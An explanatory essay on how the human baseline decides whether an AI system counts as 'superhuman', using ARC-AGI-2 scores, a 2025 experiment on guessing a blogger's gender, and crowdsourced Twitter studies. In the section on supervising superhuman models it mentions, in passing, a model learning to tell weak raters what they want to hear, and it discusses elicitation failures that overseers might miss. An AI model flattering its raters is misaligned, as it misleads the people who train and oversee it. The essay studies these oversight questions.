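# What "superhuman" means when the human standard of comparison is unclear

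## What the word claims, and what a human baseline is

In artificial intelligence, "superhuman" describes a system that does some task better than people. Researchers have used the word for programs that play chess and Go, for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and more recently for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The comparison needs a human baseline, which is the performance of particular people with a certain amount of practice, working in a certain setting. The baseline is easy to specify for chess, because strong players have trained for years and their results are on record. It is much less clear for telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, the subject of a 2025 claim, because nobody trains to do that.

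A *human baseline* is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same task as the system. The *comparison class* is the people a claim of "superhuman" is about, with their training and working conditions. The people tested can differ greatly from the comparison class. If a company tests forty office workers for half an hour and then announces that its system beats humans, the baseline is those workers' score, but the comparison class is apparently everyone.

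### Definitions that disagree

In ordinary English, "superhuman" means beyond what is natural in humans. By this definition, a superhuman score is one that no person could reach, however gifted or well taught. It is hard to show that a score meets this standard, because the standard covers people who never took the test and training that nobody has had.

Writers on AI often use a graded scale instead. A subhuman system does worse than most people, a par-human one about as well as most, a high-human one better than most, and a superhuman one better than all. The top grade, "optimal", means that no better performance is possible, and it is defined without reference to people. *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) illustrates the idea with examples from engineering, where physics limits the efficiency of any engine and information theory limits reliable communication through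 noise. Human performance is then a range of scores somewhere below the limit. For a test, the limit is the *best possible accuracy*, the highest score that any judge, human or machine, could reach from the information given. It is usually unknown. The paper concedes that in data-driven AI the limit exists in principle but researchers often can't derive it.

The top two grades, optimal and superhuman, also don't form a simple ranking. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses is optimal, but it is hardly superhuman, because any attentive adult can consistently draw against it. The best chess engines are widely accepted as superhuman, though nobody has shown that any of them is optimal.

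A third approach uses percentiles. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems into five levels of performance. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th. "Superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans. The paper separately classifies systems as narrow or general, and only a general system at the top level counts as artificial superintelligence.

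The comparison class on this ladder starts with unskilled people, moves to adults who have the relevant skill (for English writing, only those literate and fluent in English), and ends with all of humanity. This works well enough for writing. But if nobody practises a task, the middle three levels have no obvious population of skilled adults from which to take percentiles, and the top level requires beating people whom nobody has identified.

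Other authors set the standard differently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the question "compared to which humans?" but leaves it out of scope. It takes the median human as the mark for AGI, and for superintelligence it refers to outperforming large groups of experts instead of individual ones. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) uses game theory to define a superhuman AGI as one that outperforms a representative human in at least one game, is never outperformed by that human in any game, and never plays a strategy that experts judge below average. The human in this definition is a rational representative agent rather than the best of eight billion people. Ismail acknowledges that the definition is partly subjective, and that outside games like chess it isn't always clear what "superhuman" would mean. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) uses "Superhuman AGI" for a system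 that can fully replace people in real-world tasks without human intervention.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first beat a top professional at Go, is superhuman under some of these definitions and not others, though the disagreement isn't about how well it played. *From AGI to ASI* lists it among systems that are superhuman in a single domain. Morris and colleagues rate it "Exceptional", one level below "Superhuman", which they reserve for its successor AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish. On the graded scale, AlphaGo is superhuman if it would beat every living player and high-human otherwise. It falls far short of "Superhuman AGI" in *How Far Are We From AGI*, which places systems that beat people at specific benchmark tasks on its lowest level, "Embryonic AGI".

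A mathematical definition doesn't by itself settle what "superhuman" means. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligent agent to beat expert ensembles working under identical constraints. For each family of tasks, the winning margin is the agent's average lead over the experts divided by the standard error of that lead, which is the spread of the task-by-task leads divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If the margin reaches a threshold, such as 2, the agent counts as ahead in that family, and its coverage is the share of families where it is ahead. Matching the constraints is an improvement on most loose claims, but the margin measures how sure we are that the agent leads, so a tiny lead can pass if there are enough tasks. If the task-by-task leads have a spread of 50 percentage points, the agent needs an average lead of ten points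 on a family of 100 tasks, but only one point on a family of 10,000. The definition also lets the best automated systems stand in for the expert ensembles, so an agent could pass without anyone having tested a human.

### What goes into a claim

It helps to write the human side down. Let h(p, t, c) be the score of person p after training t under conditions c, where the conditions include time, tools and pay. Let P be a group of people, and let S be some way of boiling their scores down to one number. Then a system with score m is superhuman relative to P if

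m > S of h(p, t, c), taken over all p in P.

A speaker who leaves out P, t, c or S has left the claim unfinished, and changing any of them can reverse the verdict.

Whether a system counts as superhuman depends partly on S, the statistic used to summarise human performance. Suppose a thousand people take a test. Their mean score is 60%, the 99th percentile is 88%, the best person scores 93%, and the group would score 96% by voting. A system that scores 90% is superhuman by the mean and the 99th percentile but not by the best individual score or the group vote, and all four are reasonable summaries of human performance.

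A *majority vote* is the answer most members of a group give, scored as if it were one judge's answer. It can be much more accurate than any member, so a system can outperform every member of a group and still do worse than their vote. In a *forced choice between two*, the judge sees one item of each kind and must say which is which, so guessing scores 50%. If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time on this test and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time. Real votes gain less than this because people tend to make mistakes on the same items, and the vote is wrong on any item that fools most of the group.

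The maximum has a different problem: it can only rise as more people take the test, so "better than the best human" is a weaker claim after 20 test-takers than after 20,000. On a short test, the maximum also depends on luck. If a thousand people answer 20 two-choice questions by flipping coins, the chances are better than even that someone will get 17 right and appear to be an expert with 85% accuracy.

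Human baselines also differ in how much training people have had. An *untrained baseline* comes from people with no practice or feedback on the task, and a *trained baseline* comes from people who have practised it with feedback. *Attainable human performance* is the best score people could reach with good training, whether or not anyone has had that training. In the notation, it is the maximum of h over people and over kinds of training. Every honestly measured score gives a lower bound on it. In ordinary English, "superhuman" is a claim about attainable performance. An untrained baseline can refute that claim, if untrained people already outscore the system, but can't establish it.

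The human baseline also depends on the conditions people work under. A person with a search engine, a quiet day and a bonus for accuracy may perform differently from the same person hurrying through a web form. Morris and colleagues leave open whether human baselines should allow tools, and suggest that it depends on the purpose of the comparison. To judge whether a driverless car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

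Reporting the machine's score m as a single number also makes it look more solid than it is. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, treats a task as a set of instances and a distribution that determines how often each comes up. Performance is the expected result on an instance, so an overall score depends on the mix of instances. He asks what we should make of a chess computer that could defeat a world champion and still lose to an amateur. Averaged over the right opponents, it looks superhuman, even though an amateur can beat it. Scores also depend on the *gold labels*, the answers that the scorer treats as correct. Where those labels are wrong, a human or machine that answers correctly loses marks.

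### ARC-AGI-2: one score, several human standards

ARC-AGI-2 is a useful test case because its designers took unusual care with the human comparison. It is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only basics such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. The designers intended ordinary people to be able to solve them without special training.

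According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the human baseline for the hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor to ARC-AGI-2, came from only two people. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. *H-ARC* (2024) reports a much broader study of the public tasks, with about ten online participants per task. For 98.8% of these tasks, at least one participant found the solution. The average participant scored 64% on the public evaluation set, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. So even before ARC-AGI-2 existed, "human performance" on these puzzles could mean an average score of 64%, an individual score of 98%, or a group's combined score of nearly 100%.

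For the new version, *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 members of the public in a conference room, at most 34 at a time. People filled in a short survey, did a tutorial on the interface, and had 90 minutes. They got $115 to $150 for turning up and $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts across 1,848 candidate test grids, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with the results, which fits the idea that the puzzles don't draw on specialist training.

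Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*, reports that the human panel averaged 60% at $17 per task, while the news site The Decoder reports that a human panel solved 100% at about $17 per task. The 60% is an average over test-takers, whereas the 100% means that at least two people solved each task. The Decoder also describes the panel members as experts, though Chollet and colleagues call their testers non-experts.

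OpenAI's own table of September 2026, published with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model 95.0%. Set against the various human statistics, it comes out like this:

| Human statistic on ARC-AGI-2 | Value | Is 95.0% above it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the human panel, as reported at launch | 60% | Yes |
| Average over all attempts, including discarded tasks | 62% | Yes |
| Average over attempts on the final tasks | 66% | Yes |
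| Average on the final tasks, aggregated by task | 75% | Yes |
| Estimated average on the semi-private evaluation set | 53% or lower | Yes |
| Best individual on a full evaluation set | No figure | Unknown |
| Majority vote | No figure | Unknown |
| Share of tasks that at least two people solved | 100% | No |

Astra is comfortably superhuman compared with the average test-taker, whichever of the five averages is used. The same would be true of an earlier Google model, Gemini Deep Think, which had already reached 85% according to the LessWrong post.

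The 100% results from how the tasks were selected, since the designers threw out any candidate task that fewer than two people solved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* puts the average number of people who tried each task at nine or ten. If each of nine people independently had a 53% chance of solving a task, at least two would solve it about 99% of the time. Some very hard tasks can also pass, as the LessWrong post points out. A task that only one person in nine could solve has roughly a one-in-four chance of being solved by at least two people out of nine. The screening was looser still for tasks with several test grids, because solving one grid was enough. The panel can therefore reach 100% without any one person coming near it, and the post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the semi-private set. The panel's figure shows that the tasks are within human reach, but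 it is a poor description of a human competitor.

Most readers probably care most about the best individual, but that row is blank. Each participant attempted about 33 test grids on average, drawn from the whole candidate pool, while an evaluation set has 120 tasks. On 33 grids, someone whose true level was 90% could easily score five points higher or lower. The two people who took ARC-AGI-1 scored above 95%, but its puzzles are easier. It seems quite possible that a talented person with a free week could match or beat Astra here, and the published averages don't rule it out.

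The human average depends partly on how hard people tried. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked briefly at a puzzle and moved on was recorded as failing it. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn the most by skipping the hard puzzles, as the LessWrong post argues. Paying people to stay with each puzzle would probably have produced a higher average, but these data don't show how much higher.

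People and AI systems also get unequal practice. The human participants received only a tutorial on the interface, so their figures are an untrained baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the benchmark's web page, offers 1,000 public training tasks and invites developers to train their systems on them. A trained baseline would require giving people the same tasks, with answers, before the test. The gain might be small, because the puzzles are meant to make preparation useless, but none of the 407 participants was tested after such training.

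A score of 95% may also be closer to the maximum than it appears. Some puzzles are ambiguous, which is why solvers get two guesses, and according to the LessWrong post, a fair number probably have more than one legitimate answer. If so, some of the five points Astra missed are out of reach for any individual solver. The same post predicted that no system would ever score above 95%.

### Speed, breadth and cost

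A system can also be superhuman without being more accurate than people. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence: one that works like a faster human, one that works like a group of humans, and one that does what humans can't. A pocket calculator has the first kind of advantage at long division, since a careful person with enough paper will get equally good answers, but more slowly. Speed gives an advantage in accuracy only when the conditions c include a deadline, so a tight enough time limit can make almost any working program look superhuman.

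*Human ≠ AGI* notes that machines in 2020 could already translate between hundreds of languages. No individual can do that, but a professional translator might have done better on any one pair of languages. Whether a system with that breadth was superhuman depends on whether P contains individual translators or the whole profession.

Cost comparisons also depend on the choice of human baseline, as ARC-AGI-2 shows. ARC Prize reports cost alongside accuracy because it considers efficiency part of intelligence. At launch, people cost $17 per task, while OpenAI's o3-low cost roughly $200 and got 4% right. GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9%, about the estimated human average on the semi-private set, at $1.90 per task. But the $17 figure reflects the cost of bringing people to a room in San Diego. According to the LessWrong post, crowd workers on ARC-AGI-1 got $10 for attempting five puzzles, plus a possible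 $1 bonus. At around $2 per task, GPT-5.2's price advantage nearly disappears, though the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles were easier.

ARC Prize's later test, ARC-AGI-3, places players in unfamiliar game-like environments and measures efficiency by counting their actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes changing the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, so that it reflects more typical play. Together with a higher cap on the score for each level, this raised scores by only about half a point, for both people and machines, but beating the baseline now only requires using fewer actions than the median player. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra did so on 96% of levels, and concludes that it "surpasses the human baseline in action efficiency". OpenAI's launch page gives the same 96% figure but describes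 it as "effectively reaching human parity".

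## Guessing an author's gender from a blog post: the 2025 claim

In June 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, from Anthropic and several other institutions, published *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which describes a way to train language models without human answers. They wanted to try it on a task that models already do much better than people, and they chose guessing an author's gender. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, a person or model must say which is more likely the man's. The paper calls language models "strongly superhuman" at this. Its human baseline comes from five freelancers, who got 60% right on a test where random guessing gets 50%.

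### How the test worked

The posts come from the Blog Authorship Corpus, an academic collection whose bloggers reported their own gender and age. Its web page, *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, lists 8,240 bloggers aged 13 to 17, 8,086 aged 23 to 27 and 2,994 aged 33 to 47, with equal numbers of each sex in every age group. If Wen and colleagues sampled the bloggers evenly, more than two in five of their "men" and "women" were teenagers. Schler, Koppel and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of age and gender on blogging*, analysed tens of thousands of blogs and found significant differences in style and content between male and female bloggers. They report that a blog's vocabulary can reveal an unknown author's gender. But they had whole blogs, whereas the judges in the 2025 test saw a single post from each author.

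Wen and colleagues start with a pretrained model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but hasn't had the extra training that turns it into a chatbot. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has the model label the pairs itself. It begins with a few pairs, typically eight, that carry random labels. The program then picks another pair, takes the label that the model finds likeliest given all the labels so far, repairs any contradictions, and scores the whole labelled set D:

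U(D) = α × (sum over all pairs of log P(label | pair, all other labelled pairs)) − (number of contradictions)

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that all the labels follow one idea. The weight α sets how much this part counts. In the gender task, a contradiction means labeling each of two posts as more likely than the other to be the man's. Without the penalty, a model can make its labels very predictable by giving every item the same one. The program keeps a new label if it raises the score. It sometimes keeps one that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. Nobody supplies a correct answer at any stage. When the model is given the test pairs, its prompt includes the finished labels as worked examples.

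The model scored 79.7% with these self-made labels as examples, 80.5% with the true labels, and 77.0% with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The self-made labels worked almost as well as the true ones, which suggests that the model could already tell the posts apart. The method depends on this existing ability. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one with the word "sun". The model had no prior information about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

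### What the 60% measures

Wen and colleagues recruited the five annotators on the freelancing website Upwork. All were native speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing. Each labelled every pair, and their accuracy was 53.8% on 48 training pairs and 60% on 100 test pairs. Wen and colleagues don't mention any practice or feedback, so this is an untrained baseline. They don't say how long the annotators spent on each pair or what they earned.

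Wen and colleagues don't report a confidence interval for the annotators' 60% accuracy, but one can be estimated from the published figures. If the 60% comes from one answer per pair, the 95% interval for 100 pairs is roughly 50% to 69%. If it averages 500 answers from five people, the interval is probably narrower. It would be 56% to 64% if all 500 answers were independent, but they aren't, because everyone judged the same 100 pairs. Even at the top of the widest interval, the annotators would be ten points behind the model, so there is little doubt that it beat these particular people.

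The 53.8% appears to be the average accuracy of individual annotators. No whole number of correct answers out of 48 gives that figure, since 25 would be 52.1% and 26 would be 54.2%. But five people labelling 48 pairs produce 240 labels, and 129 correct out of 240 is 53.75%. The 60% is probably also an individual average, and the group's majority vote may have been better. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach about 68% by majority vote, though real annotators would probably gain less because they share some of their mistakes.

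The best annotator presumably also did better than 60%. Even if all five were equally good, the top score on 100 pairs would be about 66% on average, by luck alone. A majority vote of five independent judges would match the model's 79.7% if each judge were right about 67% of the time. That is only seven points above what these annotators managed without practice, though whether people can learn to reach it is an empirical question.

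Wen and colleagues also write that the human labels have "perfect consistency". They seem to mean this in their method's sense, that nobody named both posts in a pair as the one more likely to be the man's. Anyone who has to pick one post from each pair will pass that test, even by tossing a coin. The phrase can't mean that all five annotators agreed on every pair, because their accuracy on the training pairs would then be a whole number out of 48, and it isn't.

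### The model's score moves too

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the same gender data. It scored about 75% with no examples in the prompt and about 78% with true labels as examples, compared with about 65% and 80% in the original experiments. They aren't sure why the results differ, but the prompt format may be part of the reason. The original prompts ended with a stray space. Llama normally treats a space as part of the word after it, so a prompt that already ends in a space makes the model predict a number.

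| Judge | Accuracy on the gender task |
|---|---|
| Upwork annotators, 48 training pairs | 53.8% |
| Upwork annotators, 100 test pairs | 60% |
| Vote of five independent judges at 60% each (arithmetic) | about 68% |
| Model with no examples, in Wen and colleagues | about 65% |
| Model with no examples, in Shrivastava and colleagues | about 75% |
| Model with GPT-4o's labels as examples | 77.0% |
| Model with its own labels as examples | 79.7% |
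| Model with true labels, in Wen and colleagues | 80.5% |
| Model with true labels, in Shrivastava and colleagues | about 78% |

In the original figures, the model without examples beats the annotators by only five points, which is well within the uncertainty of the human score, and it might lose to their majority vote. In the retest, it leads by 15 points, again without examples. Whether the model outperforms people without examples therefore depends on the details of the prompt as well as on which people it is compared with.

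Shrivastava and colleagues got worse results when they ran the original code. On the gender data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%, no better than the Upwork annotators. They had checked their settings with the original team, and other researchers told them of similar problems. But a much simpler procedure, which feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples, matched true labels once they kept only confident predictions or removed contradictions. The evidence that the model can do the task therefore looks solid, even if the original method is hard to reproduce.

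The retest also casts doubt on how Wen and colleagues measured the value of human teaching. They put the annotators' labels for the 48 training pairs into the model's prompt and found that the model did much worse than with its own labels. But labels that are 53.8% correct are close to random, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that on this task the model does significantly worse with random examples than with none. The comparison therefore shows that bad examples do harm, but not how much a model could learn from people who were good at the task.

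It is also unclear whether the model had already seen these blogs. The corpus is free for research use, and Wen and colleagues had no access to Llama's training data. They give several reasons not to worry much about leaked test data in their experiments generally. One is that the untaught models scored close to chance on the three main tasks, when models that had memorised the answers might have scored higher. That reason doesn't apply to gender, where the untaught model was right 65% or 75% of the time. If it recognised some of the bloggers, its task was easier than the annotators' task.

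### The argument over the word

When the paper came up on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, some readers objected to the word "superhuman". A commenter called majormajor thought it was a stretch, because the word means "better than humans are capable of getting with training", and at a high percentile, rather than better than an average person at some random task. The annotators apparently got little training, while the model had learned from an enormous number of blog posts and information about them. Nobody has worked out how best to teach people this skill, because there is hardly any money in it. As a fairer test, majormajor imagined paying people to study the style, content and gender of most of the corpus for a couple of years, then testing them on the posts they hadn't seen.

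Another commenter replied that "superhuman" just means beyond normal human ability, so a model that beats the human labels on a benchmark qualifies. By that definition, computers were superhuman at many tasks long before language models existed. A calculator is superhuman, and not only because it is faster, since some calculations are too long for a person to finish in a lifetime.

The objector was not persuaded, and asked how anyone knows what normal human ability is on a task that people haven't trained for. Someone who has never programmed will get better code from a chatbot than they could write themselves, which by the same reasoning would make the chatbot a superhuman programmer. Yet that same day the objector had fixed code that two leading chatbots had got stuck on. In the objector's view, language models have superhuman breadth and speed but haven't shown superhuman depth.

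The calculator example helps the objection more than the reply. People have practised arithmetic for centuries, and we know that no amount of practice would let them keep up with a calculator on long sums. Nobody knows how well people could guess gender from blog posts with practice. An accuracy of 80% could be close to the best possible from a single post, or it could be something that a keen student would reach in a month. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues (2007), in *Mining the Blogosphere*, found that the main difference between male and female bloggers was how far their writing was directed outwards or inwards. The Upwork annotators might have done better if someone had told them this and let them practise.

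The objection has weaknesses too. The annotators had some relevant experience from a lifetime of reading and talking to men and women, and the retested model beat them by a wide margin without any labelled examples. Requiring a comparison with people who had studied the task full-time for two years would also make it almost impossible to call any system superhuman at an obscure task, even if it really was. But that difficulty is a reason to make a smaller claim, such as "more accurate than five untrained annotators", which is true and doesn't require knowing what people could do after two years of study.

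Another objection in the same discussion was that good labels are available even though people may be poor at guessing a blogger's gender. Bloggers know their own gender, and plenty of them would be happy to supply a post. Researchers need some true labels anyway to test their method, and it would be natural to use a few of those for training as well.

The corpus supports this, since the bloggers supplied its gender labels. True labels are an advantage in an experiment, though, because to show that a model can outdo its human teachers, researchers have to know the right answers and keep them hidden until the end. The drawback is that the shortage of good supervision is artificial, as anyone who wanted a program to guess gender would train it on what the bloggers reported.

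### Better than the people supervising

In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe the problem they had in mind as how to align superhuman models whose behaviour people "cannot reliably supervise". Aligning a model means getting it to do what people intend. People usually do this by demonstrating good answers or rating the model's own. If the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, the model may learn to tell them what they want to hear. For this problem, the comparison class is whoever supervises the model, whether or not some gifted person elsewhere could do better.

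Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) had already used the word in this relative way. Her example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as a source of health advice. It had learned so much about symptoms and remedies that it could potentially give better advice than the people one might ask on Reddit or Facebook. It therefore had the potential to be "narrowly superhuman" compared with those people, even though it didn't reliably give good advice and a doctor would know better. She contrasted this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that outplays even the top professionals and probably makes moves they couldn't reliably recognise as good.

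Her proposed experiment, "sandwiching", depends on that difference. Researchers find a task where the model's ability lies between those of two groups, such as ordinary people and doctors. They try to help the less capable group reach the same judgments as the more capable one, without using any expert input in training. They then use the experts' judgments to check whether it worked. The experiment requires some people to be better than the model at the task, so a "superhuman" model in this research is one that experts can still correct.

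Readers of Cotra's post noticed that "superhuman" can mean very different things under this standard. One pointed out that GPT-3 probably knew more than the average person about almost anything people write about, which would make it superhuman very broadly. Another thought the right comparison for health advice was the average family doctor, whom most people would actually consult, rather than crowd workers or the best doctor in the field. A third suggested creating the less capable group by giving people who could do the task too little time, or by hiding some of the facts from them. That could be useful in experiments, but it also means that researchers can make a model "superhuman" relative to its supervisors by limiting the supervisors' time.

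A stricter version, which came up in the same discussion, requires a model to outperform its trainers' evaluations and not just their demonstrations. The distinction matters for many tasks because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. But checking a guess about an author's gender is no easier than making one, because a supervisor without the true label has to make the same guess. This makes the task a clear example of one where weak performers are also weak supervisors.

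An untrained baseline is easier to justify here than for the ordinary meaning of "superhuman". AI companies hire people to label data, and training depends on how accurate those people are. If the labelers are right 60% of the time, their labels are 60% accurate, even if they might reach 80% after a course that nobody has offered them.

But instead of relying on the first five people it hires, a company could test a hundred applicants and keep the best ten, give them practice pairs with the answers, or combine their votes. For a task that mattered, it would probably do all of these. A claim that people can't supervise a model should be about the best supervision its developer could reasonably arrange. The Upwork test doesn't measure that, though it does show that quick, cheap supervision would be poor.

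Wen and colleagues' results on other tasks show how much the human standard of comparison can vary. They used their method to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to guide its training. On Alpaca, a public dataset in which each training item is labeled with one person's preference, the model's own labels did substantially better than the human ones. On Anthropic's commercial data, which has higher-quality human labels, the advantage was smaller, at 75.0% against 72.2% on a standard test of reward models.

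Wen and colleagues later ran a comparison with 5,000 examples that people had labelled to the same commercial standard. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a relatively weak model, the method still slightly outperformed human supervision. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, human supervision did better on average. Most reward models were close to chance on two difficult parts of the test, but the Sonnet model that learned from 5,000 human labels reached 66%. So more labels from better labellers can reverse the result. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to do better again once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks in question. That may be right, but the gender experiment is weak evidence for it because the human supervision there was so poor.

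### When the task is less obliging

The gender task may also suit the model unusually well. Every pair has a definite answer, and because one post in each pair is always a man's, true and false claims are equally common. The task also relies on a distinction the model already makes well. Tasks that people really can't supervise may have none of these advantages.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without them. They tested a method that is related to Internal Coherence Maximization but needs less compute, in which the model's predictions become the examples for its next round. They also tested methods that try to read the truth from a model's internal activity, and tried training on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the model would then do well on hard ones. No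 technique performed reliably well on any of the three kinds of dataset. They didn't run Internal Coherence Maximization itself or use the gender task.

The first kind contained a distraction. Each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Less noticeable distractions had smaller effects. Extra punctuation changed most scores by under five points, and a change of grammatical tense changed most by under two. In another test, Canavan and colleagues used statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt was about correctness, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness.

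Lopsided training data also caused problems, though less consistently. With maths solutions, some methods worked as well or better when every solution in the training data was wrong, which surprised the researchers. Detecting malicious computer commands was harder. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That method never used the lopsided data, because it learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one.

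The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but the methods were about equally confident about both. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, also report that the method similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. They concede that this mixture is unrealistic, and that they tested a representative range of methods, not all of them.

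Their larger concern is that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods on tasks where they have no answers to check against. In the gender experiment, the bloggers had supplied the answers, so if the model had sorted the posts by the bloggers' age instead of their gender, its score would have revealed the mistake. On a task without known answers, the same mistake could pass for superhuman insight, and supervisors who are right 60% of the time would be unlikely to notice it.

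## How well people read an author's identity from text

Five freelancers are a small sample, but other researchers had already measured people on similar tasks, some with hundreds or thousands of participants. Most of these studies asked people to judge from a Twitter user's tweets whether the user was a man or a woman. In the three main studies, individuals were right 60% to 76% of the time, groups voting together 66% to 86%, and the competing programs 69% to 83%.

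### Three experiments with Twitter users

In *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, Burger, Henderson and colleagues (2011) collected data on about 184,000 users who had linked to a blog profile that stated their gender. They trained a simple classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories, on about 147,000 of these users. It added up a weight for each word and short string of characters in a user's tweets. It correctly identified the gender of users outside its training data 75.5% of the time from their tweets alone.

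The human baseline came from 794 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each answer, a worker saw all the collected tweets from one user, 22 on average, and chose male or female. Five workers judged each user, and 60.4% of the 91,900 answers were correct. Always answering "female" would have scored 54.9%, the share of women among the users.

Accuracy varied widely between workers. The mean rises to 68.7% if each worker counts equally, so the people who gave the most answers were less accurate than the rest. Burger and colleagues attribute this to a few poor workers who did much of the work. The majority vote of five scored 65.7%, below the average worker, presumably because the poor workers cast so many of the votes. Only about 5% of the 130 people who gave at least 100 answers (six or seven people) beat the classifier. Some of them may just have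 judged easier users, because the classifier matched or beat nearly every worker on the users that worker had judged.

Some workers were probably also judging tweets they couldn't read. At five answers per user, their 91,900 answers cover 18,380 users, the whole of one of the study's test collections. Only about two-thirds of the users in the training data tweeted mainly in English, and the rest used Portuguese, Spanish, Indonesian and other languages. Burger and colleagues don't mention matching workers to languages. The classifier had thousands of labelled examples in the more common of these languages.

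People did much better in a later study of some of the same users. *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) covered 2,607 of them and used only English tweets. Its annotators also came from Mechanical Turk, but all were in the United States and had to spend at least ten seconds on each user. One task in ten was a check in which the tweets stated the answer, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed it twice. Annotators earned two cents a rating, plus small bonuses.

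Each annotator saw 20 tweets. Individual ratings were right 75.7% of the time, and the majority vote of nine annotators was right for 85.8% of users. The researchers' classifier, which could use up to 100 tweets per user, scored 82.9%, which was better than the average individual but worse than the majority vote. Screening may not explain the whole rise from 60% to 76%, since the two studies used different tweets, but nobody had trained the second set of people either.

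*Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) describes an online game in which visitors to a Dutch website guessed Twitter users' age and gender from 20 to 40 tweets per user. The game produced 41,989 usable guesses about 200 users, or about 210 per user. Players who made at least seven guesses were right about gender 71% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the researchers' program. The majority vote on gender was right for 84% of users. Players saw the correct answer after every guess, so this isn't strictly an untrained baseline, but they didn't improve as they played, and few played for long.

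The choice of judges affects measured accuracy even within one study. *Analyzing crowdsourced assessment of user traits through Twitter posts* (Flekova, Giorgi and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment with 1,000 Twitter users, in which women guessed gender more accurately than men. From the paper's figures, the women were right 75% of the time and the men 73%. The gap is small, but a researcher could move the human baseline by a point or so just by recruiting a different mix of people.

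### Right stereotypes, too much weight

People rely on stereotypes to guess an author's identity, and the stereotypes are mostly accurate. In the 2016 study, Flekova and colleagues measured how strongly each topic correlated with the annotators' guesses and with the users' real gender. The annotators linked every topic they report to the right gender. Women did write more about hair, shopping and feelings, and men more about sport, politics and business. But the annotators treated these topics as stronger evidence than they were. For example, words such as "nation", "rally" and "defend" correlated at 0.37 with guesses that the user was male, but only at 0.28 with the user actually being male.

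An annotator who exaggerates real differences needs to adjust how much weight to give them, which is easier than learning the task from nothing, and feedback might help. The annotators' labels were already good enough to train a classifier. One trained on their majority votes reached 83.4% on new users, compared with 85.3% for one trained on the true labels. The freelancers' labels in the 2025 experiment, by contrast, were close to useless.

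### Converting between single texts and pairs

The Twitter studies showed judges one user at a time. The 2025 test was a forced choice between a man's post and a woman's, which is easier because a judge who is unsure of the author's gender from one post may still be able to tell from the other.

We can measure the size of the difference with a standard model from research on perception. Suppose a number represents the judge's impression of how likely it is that a man wrote a given text. In the model, the numbers for men's texts form a bell curve, and those for women's texts form another of the same width, centred lower. The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime"). A judge who can't tell men from women has a d' of zero.

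With a single text, an unbiased judge answers "man" if the impression falls above the midpoint between the curves. The accuracy is

Φ(d'/2),

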